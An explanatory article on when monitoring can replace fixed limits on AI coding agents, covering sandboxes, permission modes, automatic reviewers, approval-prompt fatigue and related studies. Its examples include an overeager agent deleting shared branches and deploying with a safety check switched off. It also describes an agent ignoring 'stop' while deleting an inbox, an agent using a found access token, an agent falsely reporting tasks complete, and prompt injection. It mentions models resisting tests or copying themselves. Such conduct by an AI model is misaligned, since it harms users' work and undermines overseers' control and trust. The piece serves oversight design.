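# When Closer Monitoring Can Replace Limits on AI Agents

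## What is the choice between watching an AI agent and limiting it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, files or a browser. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves a person to act on it, an agent edits files, runs programs and sends data itself, so a wrong step can do damage before anyone has read it. An organisation can guard against this by limiting what its agents may do, or by letting them act and watching them closely enough to stop harm. Limits slow work down and sometimes prevent it, so it is tempting to replace them with better monitoring. For example, the AI company Anthropic now ships its coding agent, Claude Code, with a second AI model that by default reviews the agent's actions where a person used to approve them.

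### One task in ten steps

A developer might give an AI agent a short request to fix the login bug, deploy the fix, and clean up the old branches. The code sits in a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of work in the repository, either local (on the developer's own machine) or remote (on a server that colleagues share). Deploying means putting the new version on the machines that serve customers.

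The model inside the agent can access all of this only by writing requests, known as tool calls. The program around the model runs each request and returns the result, and the model then writes the next one. The job might take ten calls. The last column shows how an imagined monitor judges each call.

| Call | What the agent asks to do | Dangerous? | Monitor |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | Read the code for the login page | No | Passes |
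| 2 | Search the project for the faulty function | No | Passes |
| 3 | Edit the file | No | Passes |
| 4 | Run the tests | No | Passes |
| 5 | List all branches, local and remote | No | Passes |
| 6 | Delete local branches whose work is already in the main version | No | Flags |
| 7 | Delete every remote branch that matches a name pattern | Yes | Passes |
| 8 | Push the fix to the shared server | No | Passes |
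| 9 | Run the deploy command, which fails a preliminary check | No | Passes |
| 10 | Run the deploy command again with the check switched off | Yes | Flags |

Call 7 could erase colleagues' unfinished work, since the developer may have meant only the local branches. Call 10 releases unchecked code to customers. Both are realistic, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them in examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour.

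Several kinds of limit could block an agent's action. One is a permission, which sets which tools the agent may use and how. In Claude Code, developers write permissions as rules that allow a command, require approval for it or deny it. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these rules, while written instructions to the model only shape what it tries to do. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends cutting permissions to the minimum that the current task needs. An agent fixing a login bug would then have no permission to delete remote branches.

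A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes one in which a command can by default write only inside the project's folder and contact only approved internet domains. The operating system enforces both restrictions on the command and on any program it starts. An approval prompt holds back one proposed action until a person allows or refuses it. A pause stops all of the agent's work until someone restarts it. These are all autonomy restrictions, meaning that someone sets them in advance and they bind the agent until someone agrees to give it more freedom.

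### What a limit does that a monitor cannot

A working limit holds whether or not anyone recognises the danger. If the sandbox has no route to the deployment server, call 10 fails even when nobody is watching. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that the sandbox boundary "holds regardless of what the command does."

A monitor is a person, program or AI model that examines an agent's behaviour for signs of harm. Preventing harm with a monitor takes more steps than with a limit, because the monitor must see the action, recognise it as dangerous and stop it in time. If any of these steps fails, the harm goes ahead.

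In Claude Code, for example, a developer can type "don't push" into the conversation, and the automatic reviewer will then block attempts to push code to the server. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at every check. In a long session, the program may condense older messages to save space, and the instruction can be lost. Anthropic advises developers who want "a hard guarantee" to add a deny rule instead.

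Limits can also fail. A rule against a command matches the command's text, so it may miss the same program started in another form. Anthropic therefore points to the sandbox for restrictions that must not depend on wording. Limits also don't prevent harm inside their boundaries. A sandboxed command can still delete the project folder it is allowed to write to. Srikumar bases the case for monitoring on this weakness in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, arguing that constraints depend on people being able to predict failures, while monitoring is meant for the failures they can't predict. This is a fair criticism of rules against particular commands, but it is weaker against a sandbox that blocks everything except a short list, because it also stops actions nobody thought of.

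An approval prompt is partly a limit and partly a form of monitoring. It stops the agent's call before anyone has noticed a problem, as a limit does. Whether the call then goes ahead depends on whether the person reviewing it spots the problem, and people check less carefully as the number of prompts grows.

### Four parts of monitoring intensity

A company that says it monitors its agents may check every command before it runs, or may keep a log that nobody reads. Monitoring intensity is how closely someone watches and with what effect. It has four parts: coverage, depth of inspection, delay and power to stop.

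Coverage is the share of the agent's behaviour that the monitor examines. In Claude Code's auto mode, the setting with the automatic reviewer, calls 1 to 3 would normally run without review, because Anthropic exempts reading and most edits inside the project folder. OpenAI (2026) instead bases review on the sandbox when its own staff use Codex, its coding agent. An automatic reviewer examines requests to go beyond the sandbox, and routine work inside it proceeds without review.

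Depth of inspection is how much information the monitor has about each action. A simple filter checks one command on its own. The reviewer in auto mode also gets the user's messages and most of the earlier tool calls. Trajectory-level monitoring evaluates the whole sequence of actions, and chain-of-thought monitoring examines the reasoning a model writes as it works. Depth matters for call 7 because the text of the deletion command is the same whether the developer named those branches or the agent guessed.

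Delay is the time between an action and the judgment on it. A blocking monitor judges an action before it runs and can prevent it, while an after-the-fact monitor examines actions that have already happened and raises alerts. Passi and Singh (2026) also treat real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing as separate practices in *The Oversight Fallacy*. OpenAI's deployment of Codex uses both kinds of monitor. The automatic reviewer judges actions before they run. If security software on a machine later raises an alert about something Codex did, a second AI system goes through the logs, compares the user's original request with the agent's actions, and passes its analysis to the security team. Handing a flagged action to a person for a decision is called escalation.

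How much delay an organisation can tolerate depends on the action. If a colleague still has a copy of the deleted branches, an alert an hour after call 7 may be soon enough. If the alert comes an hour after call 10, customers will already have been using faulty code for an hour. Once a password has been sent outside the organisation, even an immediate alert can't get it back. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, says the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes of an action, how reversible it is, and what the agent's design lets the agent do.

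Power to stop covers what the monitor can do about a danger it has recognised: write a line in a log, alert a person, refuse the call, pause the session, or shut the agent down. The same monitor may have different powers at different moments. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a helper agent, the automatic reviewer can refuse any of the helper's actions sent to it for review. If the reviewer objects to the work after the helper has finished, the only effect is a security warning attached to the helper's report. Bengio and colleagues set a higher standard, under which people can "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions, by means the agent cannot tamper with.

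Strength in one part of monitoring does not make up for the lack of another. A monitor that examines every call in depth and without delay, but can only write to a log, does not reduce the harm from call 10. More monitoring is also not always better, because Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who have to deal with it.

### Misses and false alarms

The imagined monitor in the table makes two errors. It fails to flag the deletion of remote branches, perhaps because the developer did ask for a clean-up, and it flags the deletion of local branches, which would have lost nothing. These errors count toward different measures.

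The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a monitor lets through. Two of the ten calls are dangerous and the monitor passes one of them, so its miss rate is 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags or blocks. It flags one of the eight harmless calls, so its false-alarm rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. In technical papers, these are called the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, respectively.

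A single accuracy score would hide these two rates. The monitor judged eight of the ten calls correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score the same, with a miss rate of 100%. Lowering one rate also tends to raise the other. If the developer makes the monitor stricter, so that it flags every deletion and every deployment, it catches calls 7 and 10 and its miss rate falls to zero. But it also stops calls 6 and 9, which doubles the false-alarm rate to 25%. Anthropic reports the same trade-off in its own reviewer.

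The example of ten calls, two of them dangerous, understates the burden of strict monitoring, because dangerous calls are much rarer in ordinary work. If two calls in a thousand are dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 25% means about 250 needless interruptions for two useful ones. Each time, somebody has to respond or the agent has to find a way to do without the call.

### From asking about everything to asking about nothing

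Commercial products combine limits and monitors. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates a sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from an approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a wider range for Claude Code, with six permission modes. The right-hand column below applies these six modes to call 7, assuming the developer has written no special rule about it.

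| Mode | What runs without asking a person | Who decides on call 7 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Manual | Reading only | The developer |
| Plan | Reading, and commands the automatic reviewer passes; edits wait until a person approves the plan | The automatic reviewer, where available |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the project folder | The developer |
| Auto | Everything, subject to automatic checks | The automatic reviewer |
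| Don't ask | Only what someone approved in advance | Nobody: the program refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Nobody: it runs |

Three of these modes don't routinely ask a person for approval, but they handle actions that nobody approved in advance differently. "Don't ask" blocks them, "bypass permissions" runs them, and auto mode runs them unless the automatic checks block them. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how restricted an agent is. Even "bypass permissions" keeps some limits, because deny rules still apply.

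Anthropic restricts the bypass mode, which removes the checks, to containers, virtual machines and similar isolated environments, so safety depends on the isolation. It recommends a sandbox for auto mode but doesn't require one, which leaves the monitor as the main protection. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the starting setting on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justified the change with research suggesting that the mode is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. By November it was the starting setting for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. However, Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in all, auto mode pauses and approval prompts limit the agent again.

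### Why an agent does harm

What a monitor has to recognise depends on why the agent acts badly, and Anthropic distinguishes four causes. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of, as in call 10. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for instance if it thinks a shared branch is its own. An outsider can hijack the agent by planting instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, which is called prompt injection. For example, a stranger's bug report might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims of its own.

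A sandbox that stops commands from reaching the outside address keeps the passwords from being sent there, whatever prompted the attempt. A monitor, however, needs different information for each cause. Overeager behaviour looks like ordinary problem-solving and involves no hostile reasoning to detect, so the monitor must know what the user authorised. To catch an honest mistake, it needs the facts that the agent got wrong, such as who owns a branch. Planted instructions can mislead a monitor that reads the same text as the agent, so Anthropic withholds tool output from its reviewer.

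A misaligned agent may also work against the monitor. Bengio and colleagues note that models can now often detect when they are being tested, and that models in controlled experiments have tried to preserve themselves and to copy themselves elsewhere. An agent that is merely overeager or mistaken has no reason to hide what it is doing, so a monitor's miss rate measured on such agents may be far lower than its miss rate on an agent that has a reason to hide.

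## What do fixed limits prevent, and what do they cost?

### An agent cannot misuse what it does not have

An AI agent cannot send out a password it never received, so nobody has to judge its intent. A fixed limit also keeps working however many times the agent tries to get past it. For example, an operating system that blocks an agent from writing outside the project folder will block the thousandth attempt as well as the first.

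Many companies give an agent a fixed set of credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, covering everything its role might need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how much of this access a company could take away, using 600 tasks from an imaginary company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Noyan limited which permissions agents in each department could have, then added a small language model that read each task's description before work began and predicted which permissions it needed. The measure gave riskier permissions more weight; for example, reading the database counted three times as much as a low-risk permission. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

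That figure measures access removed, not harm prevented, and it includes permissions that the tasks needed. At Noyan's recommended setting, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one necessary permission, so they would have failed or gone back to a person. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks, and no setting met that standard. A larger general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld them from only 11% of tasks, but it also granted unnecessary permissions more often.

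A limit therefore needs no judgement when the agent acts, but someone or something must judge beforehand what the task requires. The limit must also work as designed, which a sandbox at OpenAI failed to do in 2026.

### Limits that fit the task badly

Limits can block harmless actions, just as monitors can raise false alarms. In the login-bug task, a rule against deleting any branch would stop the harmless call 6 along with the dangerous call 7. The broader a rule is, the more often it blocks harmless actions.

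Noyan tried blanket bans on certain combinations of permissions, based on the company's written policy. Without the task-reading model, these bans removed only 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

Narrower rules can reduce an agent's success rate much less. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that writes a separate policy for each task and enforces it in stages as the agent works. On Toolathlon, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, an agent under these policies came within 4% of its success rate with no policy. On a subset of 20 tasks, four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with the policies and 45 of 80 without them. In one case the policy helped, because it kept the restricted agent focused on the task while the unrestricted agent ran out of turns.

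When *Sapien*'s policies blocked useful work, it was often because the system had written them before seeing the real files and data, and had wrongly guessed what the agent would find. Noyan's model had a similar problem because it had only the task description to work from. An agent often discovers what a job requires while doing it, and a limit set in advance can't reflect those discoveries unless someone is available to widen it.

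### When users write their own rules

People may know their own wishes better than a model does, so another approach is to let them write the rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and personal finances. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

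Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Case-by-case approval:** the participant allowed or refused every action.
- **Automatic review:** an AI model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

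Yan excluded eight of the 121 people who completed the study, leaving 113. The exclusion criteria, registered in advance, concerned how long people took and how they answered the survey.

| | Case-by-case approval | Automatic review | Own rules |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

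People with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared. Yan later recruited extra participants for the own-rules group alone, so the full sample was not entirely randomised. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, the gap was 25.0 points (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). The late recruits therefore don't explain the result, although only 16 people in the initial sample had their own rules. The gap between own rules and automatic review was smaller, at 14.5 points in the full sample, and did not remain statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

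Protection was weaker mainly because participants rarely set real limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant proposed an action. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 cases they covered. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate actions in that category. Participants could not have known this when they set the rule, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never".

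The trial is thus weak evidence against fixed limits, and better evidence that people avoid committing to them, at least when the categories are as broad as "spend money". It is less clear why people who had written rules then approved so much. Only those who had chosen "ask" received prompts, and they may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the 40% of overreach blocked among people with written rules includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

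The own-rules group saved little time either. Its participants saw fewer prompts, but they spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds for case-by-case approval. That difference could be due to chance. They also felt no less in control than the others, despite being less well protected. These results come from a single scripted day with no real money at stake, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

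### Rules that no setting can express

Developers often know exactly what they want to forbid but have no setting that forbids it. Many write their rules for Claude Code in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads as instructions. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 of these files from public code repositories and asked how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control. A control counted only if it covered the whole rule, needed no extra code, and did not block many safe actions.

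An AI model identified 870 security rules in the files and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. Under their strict standard, the estimated share of rules with a matching control fell to 4.4%. The model had often counted a control as a match when it could block the right command but could not express the rule's condition on that command.

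Some of the rules are hard to enforce with fixed limits. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking the command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" is harder because it depends on what a file contains, and Claude Code's permission rules check commands and file locations without reading the contents. A rule to publish software only when preparing a release depends on the circumstances. A deny rule would also block proper releases, and an approval prompt would interrupt every one of them.

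A rule without a matching control may still be protected by a check the team wrote itself, such as a scanner that searches for passwords before code leaves a developer's machine. Yan did not look for these checks. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and most of the repositories had attracted little public attention. In a second collection of files, the model found matches for 25.1% of the rules. The exact share of rules with a matching control is therefore uncertain, but it was less than half in both collections.

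If a rule depends on what a file means or what someone has agreed to, there may be no ready-made limit for a monitor to replace. The organisation then has to build a check, impose a much broader ban, or rely on something that can interpret the situation.

### A written instruction is not an enforced limit

A rule in a text file looks the same whether or not anything enforces it. In the paper on the permission trial, Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

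*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares written rules with enforced ones. Coding agents worked in small software projects with approval prompts switched off, and only some had a one-page file of rules. Several tasks offered a forbidden shortcut, such as an administrator's command that deleted data. A simple program, called a gate, sat between the agent and the service it used and refused any request on a fixed list. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary in five, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests they made.

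An error in Dhuri's script spoiled the main comparison. Agents with the rules file and agents with no file were supposed to face these boundaries both with and without the gate, but they ran only behind it, so the study can't show whether the file alone would have kept them out. In a separate condition with a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those. One agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts behind the gate. In all five of its runs without the rules file, it also used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt. That suggests written rules influence agents, but five runs are too few to establish it.

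One agent also performed much worse with the file. Dhuri checked the finished code with tests that the agents could not see. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.0% of them without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The file told agents to require a unique key with any request that someone might send twice, so that a repeated payment would not go through twice. It also told them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the key requirement where the task had not asked for it, so the hidden tests, which never sent a key, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete even though its code failed more than half of the tests.

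Dhuri considers Codex's reading of the file defensible, which is part of the problem. Four agents read the same sentences, and one understood them differently. The gate left no room for interpretation, but it could work only because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance.

Developers can train models to better follow instructions to use no more access than necessary. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model and its untrained version received the same instructions, and the trained model's rate of safe success was 34.12 percentage points higher. But according to the paper, training can't provide the guarantee that an enforced permission does.

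### Lost work under real security policies

Companies already restrict what software can do on their machines, and agents have to work within the same restrictions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how such restrictions affect agents' performance. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction.

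At the open level, agents had full administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write anywhere. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level drew on a security standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It limited internet access to about 205 approved domains, made most of the file system read-only and restricted privileges further. The operating environment enforced these limits, and agents discovered each restriction only when an action failed.

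Under the strictest policy, the share of tasks each agent completed fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completed tasks but by far the largest increase in cost, so an organisation that looked only at completed tasks would have missed most of the policy's downside.

The strictest policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. On the remaining 82, average success fell from 72.5% at the open level to 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the full set of restrictions. Removing administrator rights accounted for about three quarters of this loss. The network and file restrictions appear to have a smaller effect partly because this calculation excludes the seven impossible tasks.

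The losses were mostly on tasks that the policy forced agents to solve in a new way. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution that complied with the policy, and the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before deploying an agent, an organisation can run known solutions to typical tasks under its planned limits. If a solution no longer works, the organisation should expect lost work on similar tasks, or might grant a narrow exception.

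Agents seldom gave up when an action failed. More often, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. In a closer study of two tasks with one agent, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled. The agent usually abandoned the blocked route and either rebuilt the tool it needed from source code or looked for substitute data. This is often legitimate problem-solving, but it gives a monitor many more actions to examine.

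These numbers show only the downside of the restrictions, since the study did not measure how much harm the restrictions prevented. The downside may also be smaller in a company whose daily work already fits its security rules, because Terminal-Bench's tasks were written for agents that could change the environment freely.

### Users switch costly limits off

A limit protects only while it is on. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (an instruction to the computer's command line).

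Others kept the prompts but wrote rules that exempted most commands from them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a general language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of active users with nearly unrestricted access could be 48% or about 24%.

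The 62% includes people who turned off the prompts once for a harmless command as well as people who regularly work with no checks. Some bypass sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic allows that mode. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The figures do not show why users turned the prompts off, but Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

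An organisation considering replacing a limit with a monitor should therefore compare the monitor with the limit as people use it. Suppose that a limit stops every dangerous action while it is on, but users switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If danger is spread evenly across sessions, 25% of dangerous actions get through. A monitor that users leave on could do better even if it makes mistakes. The organisation could instead prevent users from switching the limit off, but it would then have to accept the work lost to the limit.

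A pause sacrifices more useful work than any other limit, so organisations have a strong reason to end it. For example, IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI paused internal use of a model when problems emerged and later restored limited access with new safeguards.

### Where the law requires human oversight

EU law restricts the organisation's choice for some uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to detect anomalies, override the system's output and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

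The article does not generally require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, close monitoring could meet the requirement if a person can step in and stop the system. As the article is worded, an automatic monitor could not meet it without a person overseeing it.

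This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under the duty, while one that fixes login bugs ordinarily would not. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

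Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces.

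## How much protection does a person approving each action give?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person refuses the dangerous action. In 2026, Anthropic found that people refused dangerous actions about one time in seven.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

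The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer let through. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer let it through | Total |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
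| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having both a person and the automatic reviewer check every command would have raised the number of commands caught in this experiment from 937 to 943. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't explain the whole result, because even at their early rate the testers would have caught only about 179 commands instead of 143, and about 870 would still have got through.

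Even the decline may not be due entirely to fatigue. Testers who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read each request, so careless testers may have received a disproportionate share of the late prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers faced it late in a session.

### What the testers had at stake

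Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing they cared about to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer who could lose a week of work. The low stakes may have made them careless or made approval a reasonable choice. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the testers may have thought the same way about an environment that existed only for a study.

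Other features of the experiment should have helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look like ordinary work. In the login-bug task, for example, deleting remote branches looks much like the clean-up the developer asked for.

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the result in the article announcing that product as the new default. The article does not list the dangerous commands used in the comparison, and they may resemble the ones Anthropic built its reviewer to block. The comparison also measures only how many dangerous commands got through, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in the study.

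These are good reasons not to treat 89% as the reviewer's catch rate in general. They explain less well why the testers approved 910 commands that were meant to look alarming. In Yan's permission trial, which was a different kind of test, people asked to approve each action also let through 40% of the overreach. Developers working in their own code probably catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has run the same kind of planted-command test on real projects.

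### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suggests that many people approve without reading, and both figures seem to support this, but it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. One developer reads every request, refuses the five dangerous ones, and also refuses 25 harmless ones because they would waste time. Another barely reads them, refuses 30 harmless requests that look unfamiliar, and approves all five dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a miss rate of 0% and the second a miss rate of 100%. A developer who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.5%, which would look even worse if a high approval rate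 were taken as a sign of careless review.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become more careless, or agents may have made fewer requests worth refusing. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so the experiment with planted commands is much more informative than the approval rate.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is somewhat better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so the same people evidently do object to some of what an agent proposes. But a developer may reject a plan because it is a poor design, so the gap is better evidence of engagement than of safety.

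In the survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower.

### Familiar prompts stop getting attention

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. Even a well-rested person can ignore a familiar warning, so habituation is different from tiredness. A prompt that has appeared for 50 harmless commands looks the same when the next command is dangerous.

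One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was concerned about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring." In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Another interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

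Habituation could explain part of the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. It may also have lowered the initial 17%, if testers brought habits from their ordinary work. Salerno and colleagues conclude that products that learn from past approvals should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference, because they may reflect habit or time pressure.

### Attention fades during long watches

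People who watch for an occasional signal also get worse at noticing it over time. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. Volunteers watched a hand move around a clock-like display and had to report when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

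*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on this decline, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or performance feedback could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's volunteers. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Three explanations date from 1963. The first is that watchers become less able to tell a signal from the background. The second is that they can still tell the difference but want stronger evidence before they report anything. The third is that they stop looking, perhaps because they are daydreaming. According to the review, early studies suggested that the demand for stronger evidence is the main cause when events come slowly, and that the ability to tell signals from the background declines more when events come fast. Later researchers have questioned whether that ability declines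 at all.

This research applies only partly to approval prompts. Mackworth's volunteers could miss a signal because it vanished within moments, whereas a prompt waits for an answer. Their task was closer to that of a developer who watches an agent's output scroll past and intervenes when something looks wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that 57% of the 203 developers they surveyed work this way. The third explanation is the most relevant to prompts, since a person can answer a prompt without looking at it.

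### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Reviewers miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with simulated airport baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In some settings, this is partly because searchers get so used to answering "nothing here" that they do it by reflex, too soon. People who approve an agent's actions could easily develop a similar habit of clicking "allow".

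The effect can be even stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread them over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The service's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers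 that the service had missed, seven were found by all six radiologists.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in ways besides the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, but they also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which should have made them less careful.

Psychologists explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates two possible sources of error, sensitivity and the decision threshold. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a dangerous item from a harmless one. The decision threshold is the amount of evidence a person wants before calling an item dangerous. When danger is rare, it makes sense to want more evidence, because most suspicious-looking items will be harmless. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

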